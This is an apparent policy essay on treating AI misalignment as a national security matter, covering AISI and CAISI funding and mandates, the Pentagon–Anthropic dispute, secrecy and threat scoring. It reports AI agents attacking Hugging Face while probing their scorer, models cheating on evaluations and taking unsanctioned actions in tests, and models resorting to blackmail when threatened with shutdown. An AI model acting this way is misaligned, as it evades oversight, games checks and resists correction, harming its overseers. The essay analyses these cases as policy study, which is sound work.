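AISI's new name offers a rough test of how much money a security label attracts. Eight months after the change, DSIT (2025) published plans to give AISI £66 million for the current financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, enough to "maintain current operations". The label therefore brought no visible increase, though it may have prevented a larger cut.

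The increase came in October 2026, when the government announced another £120 million for AISI. Spread over the same four years, this would raise its budget by half, to £90 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the new money with that year's security incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted without authorization during testing. Those incidents were failures of control, so misalignment probably helped AISI get the increase. Most of the money went to other things, however. The table adds the National Agentic Security Unit, from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), to the figures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

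| Recipient | New money | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| AISI | £120m | Testing and research across AI risks |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to rogue AI agents |

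techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts the first four items as £415 million of spending on AI security. Adding the agentic unit brings the total to £455 million, of which biosecurity and cyber defence receive £295 million, or almost two-thirds. That leaves at most 35 per cent for misalignment, and the true share must be lower because AISI also tests whether models can help people build weapons or break into computers. The agentic unit, which receives 9 per cent, is the only recipient whose main job is to deal with AI systems that act out of control, and its work begins after something has already gone wrong.

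Smaller grants show that security money can also pay for prevention. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, AISI offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work that included preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. In July 2025, AISI also launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million and aims to keep AI systems acting as their developers intend.

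American defence research touches misalignment because the military, like other users, wants machines that follow instructions. From 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a four-year programme on AI that could explain its outputs, so that soldiers would know when to trust it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new DARPA programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control methods and robustness against attack, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Interpretability and control are central to misalignment research, while work on robustness mostly assumes an opponent. The plan set no budget for any of the three, so it is stronger evidence of interest than of funding.

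### Access to models and the power to demand it

AISI can test the newest models because their developers let it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the White House had dropped the request by October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

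American officials wanted to secure their own country's systems before sharing the models with an ally. That is a reasonable aim for a security official, but it kept a model from AISI, one of the few public bodies able to test it for loss of control. So a national security framing can reduce outside testing as well as increase it. Nobody broke the law, since no law gave AISI a right to the model.

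Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that British ministers may strengthen a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities, including from AI systems that evade human oversight, and may set up near-miss reporting. This extends the security framing to loss of control. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she said that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to AI companies.

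The United States briefly used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers disclose information about loss of control. President Biden's 2023 order covered models with the potential to cause serious harm, such as by helping people make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Developers had to report any test results on a model's ability to copy itself. Using an existing security statute lets a president act quickly, but a successor can reverse the action just as quickly, as President Trump did.

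### What secret knowledge is good for

In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given that April, Dan Jarvis said that industry could not replicate the government's classified intelligence about threats. This intelligence is most useful where people are planning harm. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads announced a filter to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic's staff could hardly have told the two apart without the agency's help.

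Intelligence services have no files on misaligned AI comparable to those they keep on other threats. The best evidence about the agents that attacked Hugging Face was in OpenAI's logs, and officials would need a right to see such logs more than a security clearance. Secret knowledge of security flaws does help with containment, because an agent that breaks out of a test uses some of the same flaws as a human hacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is already helping AISI prepare for serious incidents with autonomous agents. Once that help becomes classified, though, it also has the drawbacks of secrecy.

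### Attention and speed

Heads of government have noticed AI, but their attention helps misalignment work only if they think misalignment is a serious problem. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, used his trip to the UN in September 2026 to promote AISI, and says AI will be the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced models, which could easily cover misalignment. Trump gave AI just as much attention that week but dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

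Security agencies act quickly when they know what to do. On 22 October, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, governments and companies around the world took sites offline until the software could be repaired, which is a familiar remedy. Britain's new money for AISI, by contrast, took about three months after the Hugging Face intrusion in July and came through the annual budget. There is no established repair for a misaligned model, so a faster response would mostly mean noticing it and shutting it down sooner, which would still have been useful in July.

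### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Regulators of medicines and aircraft have more power over companies than AISI does, and they do not need an emergency to use it. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The company needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, where a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who made the same comparison for Biden's reporting duties, think governments would probably need securitization before they could register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain level of capability. Kelsey's case gives some reason to doubt this, since the United States already controlled the entry of every new drug to the market through ordinary law, and nobody had to call thalidomide a threat to the nation.

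Supporters of a security framing can reply that drug and aviation regulators took decades to gain their powers. A 1906 American law punished the sale of mislabelled medicines but did not require proof that medicines were safe. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after a poisonous syrup killed more than 100 people, and did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962, after thalidomide. Federal regulation of aircraft began in 1926, but the modern aviation agency dates from 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon.

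Drug regulation in the United States took decades to develop, mostly because legislators felt little pressure to act between disasters. After the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, Congress used ordinary procedure to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act within a year. But waiting for a disaster to create pressure is dangerous if the first AI disaster might be irreversible. The best justification for a security framing is that it can create that pressure before anyone has died.

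The European Union has since shown that a legislature can move faster without a disaster or an emergency. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the developers of the most powerful models, test the models itself and impose fines. The code of practice for those developers lists loss of control as one of four risks they must assess. This took a little over five years, and the law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission has yet to show that it will use these powers well, and five years is far too long for anyone who expects a catastrophe within two. But Britain, which created its institute within a year and later gave it a security label, still needs companies' permission to test their models.

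## Secrecy and concentrated power as costs

Even when a company lets AISI test a model, the public may learn little about what the testers found. Security agencies routinely restrict information. Officials classify documents by how much damage a leak would do, and only people the government has vetted may read them. Need-to-know rules limit access further, so a cleared submarine engineer can't read files about satellites. Agencies also test equipment in secret, and many of their employees must submit articles and books for review before publishing them.

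American law can also impose secrecy on people outside government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone writes it down, and the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. A government that treated misalignment as a security matter would have these tools available.

### Why secrecy suits defence better than alignment

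A navy hides the weak spots in its sonar because an enemy who doesn't know about them can't exploit them. But a misaligned system can do harm without anyone exploiting it. If training has taught a model to conceal its mistakes, it will conceal them whether or not the flaw is public, and its owner may be the first to be harmed. Secrecy then provides very little protection, and it reduces the number of people looking for the flaw.

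Suppose that five insiders examine a system if it is secret, thirty people examine it if it is public, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a certain flaw. All five insiders would miss it 59 per cent of the time, but all thirty people would miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If the flaw is a hole in a missile defence, an enemy must discover it to exploit it. If the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of discovering an unrepaired hole in a secret design and an 80 per cent chance in a public one, the risk of an attack through the hole is about 3 per cent in both cases. If the flaw is instead an unwanted aim that will cause trouble unless one of the examiners notices it, the risk of trouble is 59 per cent with secrecy and 4 per cent without.

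These invented numbers overstate the benefit of openness, because people trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things, and someone who finds an unwanted aim may not know how to remove it. However, while a navy does not want its enemy to fix a faulty sonar, every country has some interest in its rivals' AI systems staying under control. Officials may still hesitate to share alignment methods, because an AI that follows instructions reliably is also a better weapon.

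### What should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. A thief who copies them can run the model, train away its refusals and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. Details of how a model helped design a pathogen would also be useful to a criminal but would teach alignment researchers little. Developers usually fix ordinary software flaws before the details are published.

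Tests are a harder case because developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen the answers to a published test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their scorer worked, and a more capable system might use published details of a test to behave well only while taking it. Testers therefore have reason to keep some questions private while they are in use. Testers can still show these questions to outside researchers, because the aim is only to hide them from models.

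A workable rule for secrecy would depend on whether someone could use the information to do harm. Model weights, recipes for weapons and unrepaired flaws would stay secret. After a delay for repairs, developers would publish what a model did against their wishes, how they had trained it and how their staff responded. Some findings would fit both categories, because an account of how an agent broke out of a test can also teach a hacker. Someone other than the developer should probably decide what to remove from those findings before publication.

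### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. The chip would keep calls private from everyone except the government. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that every encrypted message began with a copy of its key, locked with a second key that the government knew. Investigators with a warrant could unlock the copy and listen.

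The NSA classified the cipher and put it in tamper-resistant hardware, partly because engineers who knew the cipher could have built compatible devices that sent no key to the government. But officials let a small team of outside experts study the cipher, and the team reported in 1993 that it was strong.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, then tested a prototype of a related device, a plug-in card called Tessera. His paper *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that users could shut the government out without knowing how the cipher worked. The receiving device used a checksum, a short number calculated from the key and other data, to check that the locked key was present. If the checksum was wrong, the device refused to decrypt the message. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A user could try random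 data until some passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and send that in place of the locked key. The message would still have strong encryption, but investigators would recover nothing from it.

NIST (1994), the federal standards agency that had worked on Clipper with the NSA, replied that the technology still met its basic design objective. AT&T noted that a telephone call, unlike a stored message, happens in real time, which leaves little opportunity for guessing. Dorothy Denning, one of the experts who had reviewed the cipher, did not think the flaw undermined the chip. These were fair points, and the flaw was only one of several reasons Clipper failed over the next few years. Another was public distrust of a key held by the government.

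The case is relevant to alignment because the flaw was in the mechanism that the chip's owners relied on for control. Cleared experts had concentrated on the cipher, and Blaze, who was outside the programme, found the weakness elsewhere. He needed access to the device, but not to the details of the cipher, which remained classified until 1998. The case therefore supports giving critical outsiders access and letting them publish, but it is a poor argument for publishing everything.

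### What governments publish about AI models

Governments have so far decided case by case how much to release about their tests of AI models.

| Test | What the public received |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, by AISI and its American counterpart, 2024 | Technical reports |
| Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by the American body, 2025 | A technical report |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by both bodies, 2025 | Summaries, after OpenAI had repaired the flaws |
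| Seven models in a cyber exercise, by AISI, 2026 | An incident report that named the models at fault |
| Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, by the American nuclear weapons agency, from 2024 | News of the tests and of a filter, but no detailed results |

Secrecy about the nuclear tests is easy to defend, but the DeepSeek report shows a different problem with letting governments choose what to publish. It found the Chinese models less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary used it to argue against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be right, but a government has less reason to publish a report that embarrasses its own companies. AISI also has a reason to be discreet because it depends on developers' permission.

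Secrecy would have limited what people could learn from the incidents of 2026. Because the reports were public, Wijk and colleagues could correct the first account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and journalists could use OpenAI's own dates to show that it had missed warnings. AISI named the models in its exercise, so readers could see that one of them was responsible for nearly all the unsanctioned actions. Any developer can now check whether its own tests include tasks that have no legitimate solution. If OpenAI had shown its logs only to intelligence officers, few of the people who could use these lessons would have learned them.

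However, companies kept much of their work secret before governments took an interest. They seldom publish their weights, training data or methods, and they never intend to release some of their models, such as the main one in the Hugging Face attack. If a security law made a company report such a model to officials in confidence, those officials would still know more than they do now. The public would lose information only if classification also stopped the company, or a researcher it had given access, from publishing what they would otherwise have published.

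### Experts and the authority to define the danger

Secrecy also affects whose opinion counts. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, treated computer security as a distinct sector with its own threats and referent objects. They argued that the security of networks and individuals matters politically because of its connections to the state, society, the nation and the economy. They also described "technification", in which speakers present a problem as one that only technical experts can understand and that has a politically neutral solution. Few ministers can check what a computer scientist tells them about a network, so experts gain authority to decide both what the threat is and how to respond to it.

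Securitization shuts down debate on the grounds that there is no time for it, and technification does so on the grounds that outsiders are not qualified to take part. The two reinforce each other. If the only people who can read an AI's logs tell a minister that it may escape within days, the minister has little choice but to believe them.

Many of the experts on misalignment work for the companies whose products are in question. Classification would make this worse, because only experts with clearances could contradict them. Ignoring experts would be no better, because they are needed to read the logs. The better protection is to let experts with different employers examine the same evidence, as OpenAI did, within limits, after the July intrusion.

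### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Experts at a company have much less authority when the government can punish the company. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the terms for military use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. The company argued that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks by itself.

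On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

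A commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Hegseth also objected to "unelected tech executives" having a say in how the armed forces fight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that judges may review security decisions, but thinks that a vital supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

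Anthropic answered that its limits existed only in the contract. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see how the Pentagon used the model, change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tested each model before approving it. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had not treated Anthropic like one. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official negotiating with Anthropic told it that a deal was "very close".

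On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malice.

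The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts for now, while the California court's injunction still blocks the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

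### What the dispute means for alignment

So far, a government has succeeded in using a security power against a developer's restrictions, at least in defence contracts. The damage to Anthropic has been limited, since it still went public successfully about two months after the ruling. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use this law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

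The appeals court's reasoning matters more for alignment than the contract does. The majority accepted that Anthropic could not change Claude after delivery, but held that the way the company trained it could still constrain military operations. Developers align models largely through training, which includes teaching them to refuse some requests. A model cannot be aligned with both its developer and its user when they want different things. The Pentagon considers a model defective if it refuses a lawful order, even though the model may be working as Anthropic intended.

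The case may also make companies less candid. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped to justify the designation, although the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has since supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI. Anthropic has continued to publish such warnings, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might be more careful about doing so.

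Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. Among the reasons, he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Michael is also setting up the government's early-warning system for AI companies. A company whose model misbehaved would have to report the problem to someone who had used his office to exclude a supplier he no longer trusted. Companies would have less reason to hesitate if they reported to an independent body like the ones that investigate air crashes.

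The appeals court also excused the Pentagon for skipping procedures the law required. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited the urgency of national security, because war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. An official claimed there was no time for the usual rules, and an audience with authority agreed. This is closer to securitization than anything the government has done about misalignment, and the target was a company that wanted tighter limits on its own AI.

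Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives still has merit, because a private company should not decide by contract what an army may do. But an angry defence secretary is not much better at judging whether an AI is reliable enough to kill people unsupervised. Congress could limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by ordinary law, and those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

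## How a search for adversaries can miss failures without one

The Pentagon could act against Anthropic because it had a company to exclude. When an AI system fails in a way nobody intended, officials may have no one to exclude, prosecute or deter. An agency whose job is to find hostile actors may never notice such a failure.

The claim is that organizations built to find hostile actors will detect fewer unintended failures, and spend less on preventing them, than the likely harm would justify. The comparison with likely harm is essential because an agency that spends nine-tenths of its budget on catching spies isn't neglecting other dangers if spies do nine-tenths of the damage. Such neglect could occur even if officials do their assigned jobs well.

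### Evidence, incidents and remedies

Intelligence officers learn about threats by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and tracing money. These methods work on people who make plans and talk about them. An analyst who suspects a spy at an AI company will ask for its staff list long before its training data, but evidence of an unwanted aim in an AI system is mostly in the developer's records.

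The definition of an incident can have the same effect. If it covers only break-ins and theft, nobody opens an investigation when a model quietly leaves faults in the code it writes for its own developer. Hugging Face, which was under attack, noticed OpenAI's agents well before OpenAI did.

Officials also tend to look for problems they can act on. A security agency cannot normally retrain a private company's model, so staff who hear that a model has learned something undesirable can do little except pass the report on.

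### How a scoring rule can hide a danger

Threat analysts often judge an opponent by capability and intent, and the simplest way to score these is to multiply them. The table uses invented numbers to compare that rule with one that multiplies the probability of a harm by its size.

| Danger | Capability × intent | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals a model | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |
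| A model fails in a way nobody intended | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 90 = 18 |

The unintended failure scores zero under the first rule, and would even if the model became far more capable. Under the second rule, it ranks above the theft. The second rule does not inherently favour either danger, and it would put the theft first if officials put the chance of the failure below about 13 per cent.

An agency could keep the first rule but count the AI's own aims as intent. An intent of 0.7 would give the failure a score of 0.63, higher than the theft's. But officials would then have to treat the AI as an enemy, which Salib and Goldstein think could give a capable system a reason to attack first. Failures that involve no plan, such as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, would still score close to zero.

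### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Their records since then offer a test of the claim.

The British announcement in February 2025 focused on hostile people. DSIT promised protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and arranged for the institute to work with the defence ministry's scientists. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Bias in a model is usually unintended, so the remit excluded one kind of unintended failure, although ministers said that bias had never been the institute's priority and that others in the department dealt with it. Ten days later, the technology secretary told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

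The American change went further. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the adversaries' models.

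The mandate does not mention misalignment or loss of control. It would clearly cover a hidden aim in a Chinese model, but it would cover the same aim in an American model only through general wording about threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad". Its list of demonstrable risks is not exhaustive, so the mandate permits work on misalignment but does not require it.

The centre has since changed its name again. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, President Trump ordered agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name and repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word.

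The American mandate may have narrowed for reasons other than a security framing. Carvao (2025) saw the first name change as a turn from long-term risk towards innovation, speed and global competition. Lutnick complained that regulations had been imposed "under the guise of national security", and he told the centre to resist burdensome foreign rules. However, MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

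### What the British institute has published

UK AISI published 72 blog posts between its change of name and 26 October 2026. The table sorts these and the 25 earlier posts, going back to February 2024, by the main subject of each title and summary. "Misalignment" includes loss of control, methods of preventing it and grants for such research. "Misuse" includes hacking ability, biological tools, crime and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Most of the "other" posts are about measurement methods, software, partnerships and the institute itself.

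| Main subject | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 1 (4%) | 18 (25%) |
| Misuse | 2 (8%) | 17 (24%) |
| Chinese models | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Other | 22 (88%) | 35 (49%) |

Some posts could go in more than one group. A test of whether agents can break out of a sealed environment counts here as misalignment, but it also measures hacking ability. A study of flattery counts as "other", although it describes a mild form of misalignment. Classifying such cases differently would put the later misalignment count between about 15 and 21.

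Misalignment's share rose sharply after February 2025, when it should have fallen if a security label caused neglect. The rise doesn't show that the label helped, because many early posts were organizational news and AI agents became much more capable in the meantime. The institute wasn't simply reacting to scandal either, since 13 of the 18 posts appeared before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

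Some of this work tests for failures that no outsider has caused. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to engage with the research. In another study, the institute tried ten ways to detect a model that deliberately performs below its ability.

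The institute has also raised money for alignment research. Its international fund, the Alignment Project, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with up to £1 million for each. Not all of this is British security spending, because the security institute persuaded foreign governments, companies and charities to contribute.

Tests of hacking ability have revealed misalignment too. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the unsanctioned actions it disclosed in August also happened during a cyber exercise. A test of what a hostile user could do with an agent gives the agent hours to do something nobody asked for, though staff still have to read the transcripts with that possibility in mind.

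Britain built AISI as a safety institute, hired people who worried about loss of control, and changed the name later. The strongest objection to using this record is that Britain did not build AISI to find hostile actors. AISI therefore shows that an agency with a security label can work on misalignment, but not that an agency created to hunt spies would do the same. AISI selects risks that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security, and neither condition requires an enemy. One of its subjects is AI systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight".

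Some security specialists outside government have also studied the problem. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) treats alignment as a difficulty for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that want to use advanced models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took a method for predicting enemy attacks and adapted it to loss of control.

### What the American centre has published

The American record is closer to what the neglect claim predicts. Since June 2025, CAISI has published at least five assessments of Chinese models. It judged that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at release but still behind the leading American ones, and it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The others covered earlier DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the British institute, Kimi K3.

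At least three other publications deal with misuse or closely related risks. One is a post about competitions to attack AI models. Another is a chemistry benchmark, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a way for agencies to judge a model's risk. The third is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February 2027. "Uplift" usually means the extra ability a model gives its user.

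The work closest to misalignment is a pair of posts on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* about models that cheat on tests. Cheating is an example of behaviour that no adversary causes. CAISI treated it mainly as a measurement problem, because a model that cheats gets a misleading score.

These counts are minimums and give little information about the centre's private work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials then told the centre to stop publishing assessments while they carried out an executive order that gave security more weight. Results on two later Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, have still appeared. The centre may know a good deal about misalignment in American models that is not public.

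Developers' own documents provide a partial check. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the reports accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The British institute has far more money and staff, so differences in how the two governments define a threat don't explain the whole gap.

The emphasis on Chinese models, however, comes from the centre's instructions. According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to research and publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Its staff could presumably study unwanted aims in American models if a president told them to, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

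### Lower safety standards in a race

Officials can also notice an unintended failure and decide to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an AI arms race encourages this. The paper focuses on the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act.

They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He observed that military organizations tend to give more weight to the regime's welfare than to harm to individuals.

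Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over deciding how much AI risk is acceptable, as well as estimating it. Legislatures and international bodies have not agreed on a threshold for that risk, which leaves room for the companies and their allies to argue that falling behind China would be worse than deploying an unreliable system. Engineers use "safety case" to mean a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, but the companies and their allies use this and similar terms much more loosely. A military AI can then seem to meet a standard that nobody has applied to it. Khlaaf and Myers West call this self-fulfilling because adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the systems that the United States had adopted to stay ahead of them.

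Khlaaf and Myers West treat warnings of extinction and talk of a race as parts of one push for speed, but the two often lead to opposite demands. Scher and colleagues, for example, fear extinction and want to ban large training runs, which is about as strict a threshold as anyone could set. Starr's method also requires estimates of how often a system fails and how many people die as a result. Engineers can estimate this for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a new model's unwanted aims. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that a system whose risks nobody can estimate has no place in a weapon. That answer is strong for weapons but gives less guidance about an office assistant.

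Their history is also evidence that security thinking need not neglect accidents. Starr worked out his methods during a nuclear arms race. The Pentagon still has a standard, MIL-STD-882, for eliminating hazards in its equipment or reducing the risk from them, and a fire on a ship can count as a hazard under it whether or not an enemy started the fire. Whether a security organization neglects unintended failures therefore depends largely on its mandate, at least for failures that happen at a definite time and place.

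### Harm with no attack and no faulty system

Some harm might build up over years without an identifiable attack or faulty system. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future this way. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that need will shrink, and people's influence may shrink with it. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it, and no AI would have to seek power.

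Suppose that each year organizations hand over to AI 5 per cent of the important decisions that people still make. After 14 years people would make fewer than half of the important decisions they make now, and after 40 years about 13 per cent. An alarm set to go off if people lost a tenth of their remaining decisions in one year would never sound. If every model did what its owner asked, testing individual models would reveal nothing wrong either.

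This is a forecast, and the 5 per cent rate is invented. Voters could also notice the trend and reverse it, at least in the early years, while they still had most of their influence. But they would need someone to measure it using figures from employers and tax offices, where an intelligence agency has little reason to look.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) offers a different reason to look beyond the single faulty model. Language models learn from records of how people treat one another, which include threats and unequal bargains as well as kindness. In simulated tests, many leading models have resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted or someone threatened to shut them down. Sornette and colleagues interpret the blackmail as a tactic people often use when they have leverage and few other options, rather than as a sign of malice. They think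 training can make such tactics rarer but cannot reliably remove them. They think the main danger is that AI will amplify human power and conflict, and remove the delays that have given institutions time to correct their mistakes.

Their account explains blackmail better than it explains the differences between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than OpenAI's model in the British exercise, although Anthropic and OpenAI presumably train their models on much the same human writing. The point about speed would hold even if every developer trained its models well, because well-behaved models could also help people pursue quarrels faster than courts and parliaments can settle them.

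UK AISI has begun to study some of this, including how AI could reduce people's autonomy and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. Several posts in the "other" group are part of this work, including an analysis of 177,000 tools used by AI agents and a pilot study of productivity at work. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. A broad mandate can therefore lead a security institute to study slow harm.

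Getting governments to treat a gradual loss of influence as a security threat is harder, because of the security framing itself. Someone who wants emergency action has to say that time is running out, and a loss spread over 40 years has no obvious moment to say so. If officials wait until the loss is large enough to count as an emergency, the public may no longer have much power to give or refuse the consent they need.

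## Managing misalignment as a risk under ordinary politics

Governments can act on a danger without declaring that time is running out. They inspect bridges every year, for example, without claiming that one is about to fall. Olaf Corry named this approach "riskification" in *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012), a paper about climate change. He distinguished threats from risks by how they cause harm. A threat causes harm directly, and governments try to repel it. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible. Governments can seldom remove a risk altogether, so they keep taking precautions and making society less vulnerable.

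An AI agent that is deleting a hospital's files is a threat, while the training method that produced it, the weak barrier it got past and the hospital's lack of paper records are risks. Technicians might stop the agent in an hour, but fixing the other three problems could take years.

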